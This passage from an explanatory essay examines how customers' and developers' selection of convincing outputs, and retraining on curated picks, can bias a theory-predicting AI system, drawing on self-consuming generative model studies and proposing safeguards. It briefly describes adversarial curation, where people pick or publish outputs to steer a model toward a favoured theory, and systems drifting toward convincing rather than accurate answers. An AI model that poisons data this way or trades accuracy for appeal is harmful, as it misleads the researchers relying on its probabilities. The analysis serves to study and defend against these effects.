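A single choice by customers could have a moderate effect. Suppose a company trains ten versions whose estimates of A's probability scatter around 33%, with a typical error of 5 points, and customers prefer the version most favourable to A. That version would give A about 41%. If more training reduced the typical error to 1 point, the favourite would give about 35%. Accurate posterior matching therefore limits the effect of customers' choices, because the versions differ less. The shift needn't accumulate if every new version starts from scratch with the same objective, but it could if the company built each version on the last favourite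 and stopped training before the inherited error had gone.

Even a modest shift of this kind is harder for the oncologists to notice than their own selection of samples. The system would now report 41% beside theory A, and showing them that number would no longer correct any error.

Choosing settings can do more damage, because some settings change the posterior that the network is trained to match. In the earlier example, changing the description language alone moved A's posterior from 6% to 80%. If developers try several languages and keep the one whose results look most sensible to them, they are choosing the answer by taste before training is complete. This would violate Bengio and colleagues' separate requirement that the prior and dataset serve purely as epistemic inputs. Fixing the language before looking at any theories would help, but developers would then have to keep it even if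 it turned out to be clumsy.

A developer's rules cannot control competition between companies. If customers leave an honest system for a more convincing one, convincing systems may come to dominate the market, even though no company chose its checkpoints based on sales.

### Retraining on what people chose

Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures per request, and the user enlarges a favourite. The dataset JourneyDB collected only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from users' choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when models are repeatedly trained on generated outputs that people have selected.

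In each round, the current model produces K samples, and a user picks one of them with probability

P(the user picks x<sub>k</sub>) = e<sup>r(x<sub>k</sub>)</sup> / (e<sup>r(x<sub>1</sub>)</sup> + … + e<sup>r(x<sub>K</sub>)</sup>)

where r is the user's reward for a sample. With K = 2 this is the Bradley-Terry model. The next model then trains to reproduce the picks, without seeing the rewards or the rejected samples. When K is very large, each round multiplies a sample's probability by e<sup>r</sup>, apart from rescaling. After t rounds the factor is e<sup>tr</sup>, which is exactly what approval training produces with a penalty of β = 1/t. The developers would have carried out approval training without intending to.

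For any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e<sup>r</sup> rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (variance of e<sup>r</sup>) / e<sup>r*</sup>

where r* is the highest reward the first model can reach. The average therefore keeps rising as long as some outputs appeal more than others. In the limit, the model produces only outputs with the highest reward, in the same proportions to one another as in the first model.

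The theorem assumes that the reward has an upper limit and that the first model gives some probability to the best outputs. It also assumes that all users judge by the same fixed reward, that the training data contains only the outputs they pick, and that each new model reproduces those picks perfectly. The proof doesn't require the reward to be related to quality or truth.

For the oncologists, one round of strict best-of-four selection followed by retraining gives a model that produces A 80% of the time. In the next round, B is selected only if all four samples from that model are B, so A rises to 99.8%. Under the less strict rule of Ferbach and colleagues, with readers' approval (0.9 for A and 0.3 for B) as the reward, A reaches 44% after one round, 55% after two and 95% after eight. A weaker preference still leads to a model that produces A almost every time, but it takes more rounds.

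Ferbach and colleagues ran the cycle on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model was generating almost only airplanes within ten rounds.

In a second experiment, which is more relevant to theories, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The classes still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds of image. Similarly, readers with no preference for genes could still favour single-gene theories because they find clear-cut stories easier to judge.

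Mixing in real data slowed this down. With one curated image for every two real ones, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the real data, but for K = 4 it applies only when curated samples make up less than a quarter of the training data.

A's share can stabilize and still be biased. Suppose that, for each new model, the oncologists' developers combine one part strict best-of-four winners with two parts fresh samples from the original posterior. A's share would settle at about 54% instead of approaching 100%, which is still well above one third.

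### Attacks and changing tastes

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) later relaxed some of the assumptions by considering people who deliberately choose samples to mislead the model. On CIFAR-10, adding real data brought the generated images closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount was not enough to defend against the attack. A company that wanted theory A to succeed could similarly publish system outputs that supported it.

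In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that the output users see changes their preferences, which move a little after each round toward the average features of what the new model produces. For example, oncologists who read mostly single-gene theories for several years may come to expect them.

Wei and colleagues find that training only on users' picks has many possible end points instead of one. Any single output can come to dominate, with users' preferences fixed on its features. Their theorem guarantees this outcome, which they call "winner lock-in", when an output starts with nearly all the probability and users' preferences start close to its features. This is worse than a fixed bias because the winner may owe its position to an early lead and not to any lasting preference.

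They prove that the model and the preferences settle at the same equilibrium from any starting point if every round includes enough reference data, meaning data that the users' picks have not altered. Their bound on how much one round of selection can magnify a difference between two models is at least sixfold, so a guarantee that relies on it needs picks to make up less than a sixth of the data, and much less if users are choosy. Real systems may still settle with a larger share of picks.

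### Recording why people chose a theory

All these models learn to reproduce their training examples, so theories that are more common in the data are more common in the output. A Predictor instead has to explain its records. Bengio and colleagues keep the effects of deployment out of the current dataset but allow them in later datasets as ordinary contextualized records. A published theory would then normally appear as a communication act.

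Suppose the next dataset records that a group read four samples from the earlier system and published A because it found A the most convincing. The system drew the samples using only the old trial records, and the group added no evidence of its own, so the publication is equally probable whether A or B is true. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and A stays at 33% however many groups do the same. Under the retraining model of Ferbach and colleagues, the same choices would raise A to 99.8%.

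The calculation depends on knowing where the theory came from. If the record shows only that specialists published A, the Predictor may treat each paper as an independent endorsement. Ten such papers would then raise the probability of A to 97%, as the ten independent reviews did in the earlier example.

The source, venue and date attached to a communication act wouldn't show that an AI system had proposed the theory, or that the group had rejected three other samples. Researchers could state both in their papers, and developers could keep a log of everything the system produced. A log would help identify copied theories, but theories that people rewrote or discussed with colleagues would be harder to trace.

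The Predictor also needs to model why people adopted the theory. If the group checked A against its own unpublished measurements, the paper is some evidence for A. If years of reading similar theories have changed specialists' tastes, as in Wei and colleagues' model, a recent endorsement may be weaker evidence than an older one, and a Predictor that assumed constant tastes would miss the change.

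Even perfect records don't undo the effect of selection on research. If everyone works on theory A, the next dataset will contain many measurements relevant to A. This does little harm if the only rival is B, since evidence against A is then evidence for B. But if there are 200 theories, refuting A would do little to show which of the other 199 is right, and researchers would probably turn next to whichever of them was most convincing.

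### Possible safeguards and their costs

The oncologists could choose a theory in several ways. The last row of the table assumes a trial that identifies the correct theory 90% of the time, whichever it is:

| How the oncologists choose | They choose A | Their choice is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most convincing of four samples | 80% | 40% |
| One random sample | 33% | 56% |
| Most probable of four samples | 1% | 66% |
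| Result of a new trial | 37% | 90% |

**Releasing random samples** keeps the attention each theory gets in proportion to its probability. This is somewhat less accurate than choosing the most probable theory, but A still gets some attention. The loss of accuracy grows with the number of theories, and a random sample from 200 is usually a poor candidate for an expensive trial. Some samples will also be hard to read. A public release doesn't stop journals or other readers from selecting later.

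If the oncologists saw the rival theories side by side with their probabilities, they would know that B is twice as probable as A. This works only if the list includes the important rivals and the probabilities are right. A list also takes longer to read than one good story. Developers could test this approach cheaply by giving different groups of specialists the same theories with and without probabilities, then comparing which theories they would fund. The closest evidence so far is from the alien diseases, where clear probabilities changed people's choices.

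New experiments are the best basis for choosing because they bring in evidence that neither the system nor its readers had. In this case they required three years and a trial. They can't distinguish theories that make the same predictions, and someone still has to decide which experiment to run. A sensible rule would be to run the affordable experiment that best distinguishes the probable rivals, regardless of which theory people like most. The theorem of Ferbach and colleagues suggests that if the reward in each round came from reliable tests instead of users' tastes, the same retraining cycle would concentrate on theories that pass. It would still reduce variety, and it would favour theories that passed only because of flaws in the tests.

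Choosing models without approval data deprives developers of useful information. Users' complaints can reveal confusing explanations, broken software or a wrong calculation. Developers could still use these reports to find errors, provided they confirmed each error independently and didn't rank models by how many people were satisfied. They could also use ratings to improve a separate program that only writes up the theories. This wouldn't change the Predictor's probabilities, but the program might learn to make A sound more certain than 33%, so the software would have to print the number unchanged.

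Bengio and colleagues report no experiment on consequence-invariant model choice. The closest evidence is the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, which rewarded correctness instead of approval, but it changed only the training reward and didn't test how developers choose among finished models.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the addition of reference data more directly in their CIFAR-10 experiments, as did Wei and colleagues with two image generators on CIFAR-10 and the language model GPT-2 on news articles. Wei and colleagues also developed an algorithm that chooses which reference data to add, and how much, to preserve a required level of diversity at the lowest cost.

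Applying this to theories would require theories that nobody had selected for their appeal. Old journals wouldn't work, because authors and editors have already filtered the theories in them. Developers could save a large random set of the system's samples before anyone reads them and use it in later training. The set would preserve any errors in the original posterior. It would also become outdated as new trial results arrived, so developers would have to recompute the probabilities and draw a new set each time.
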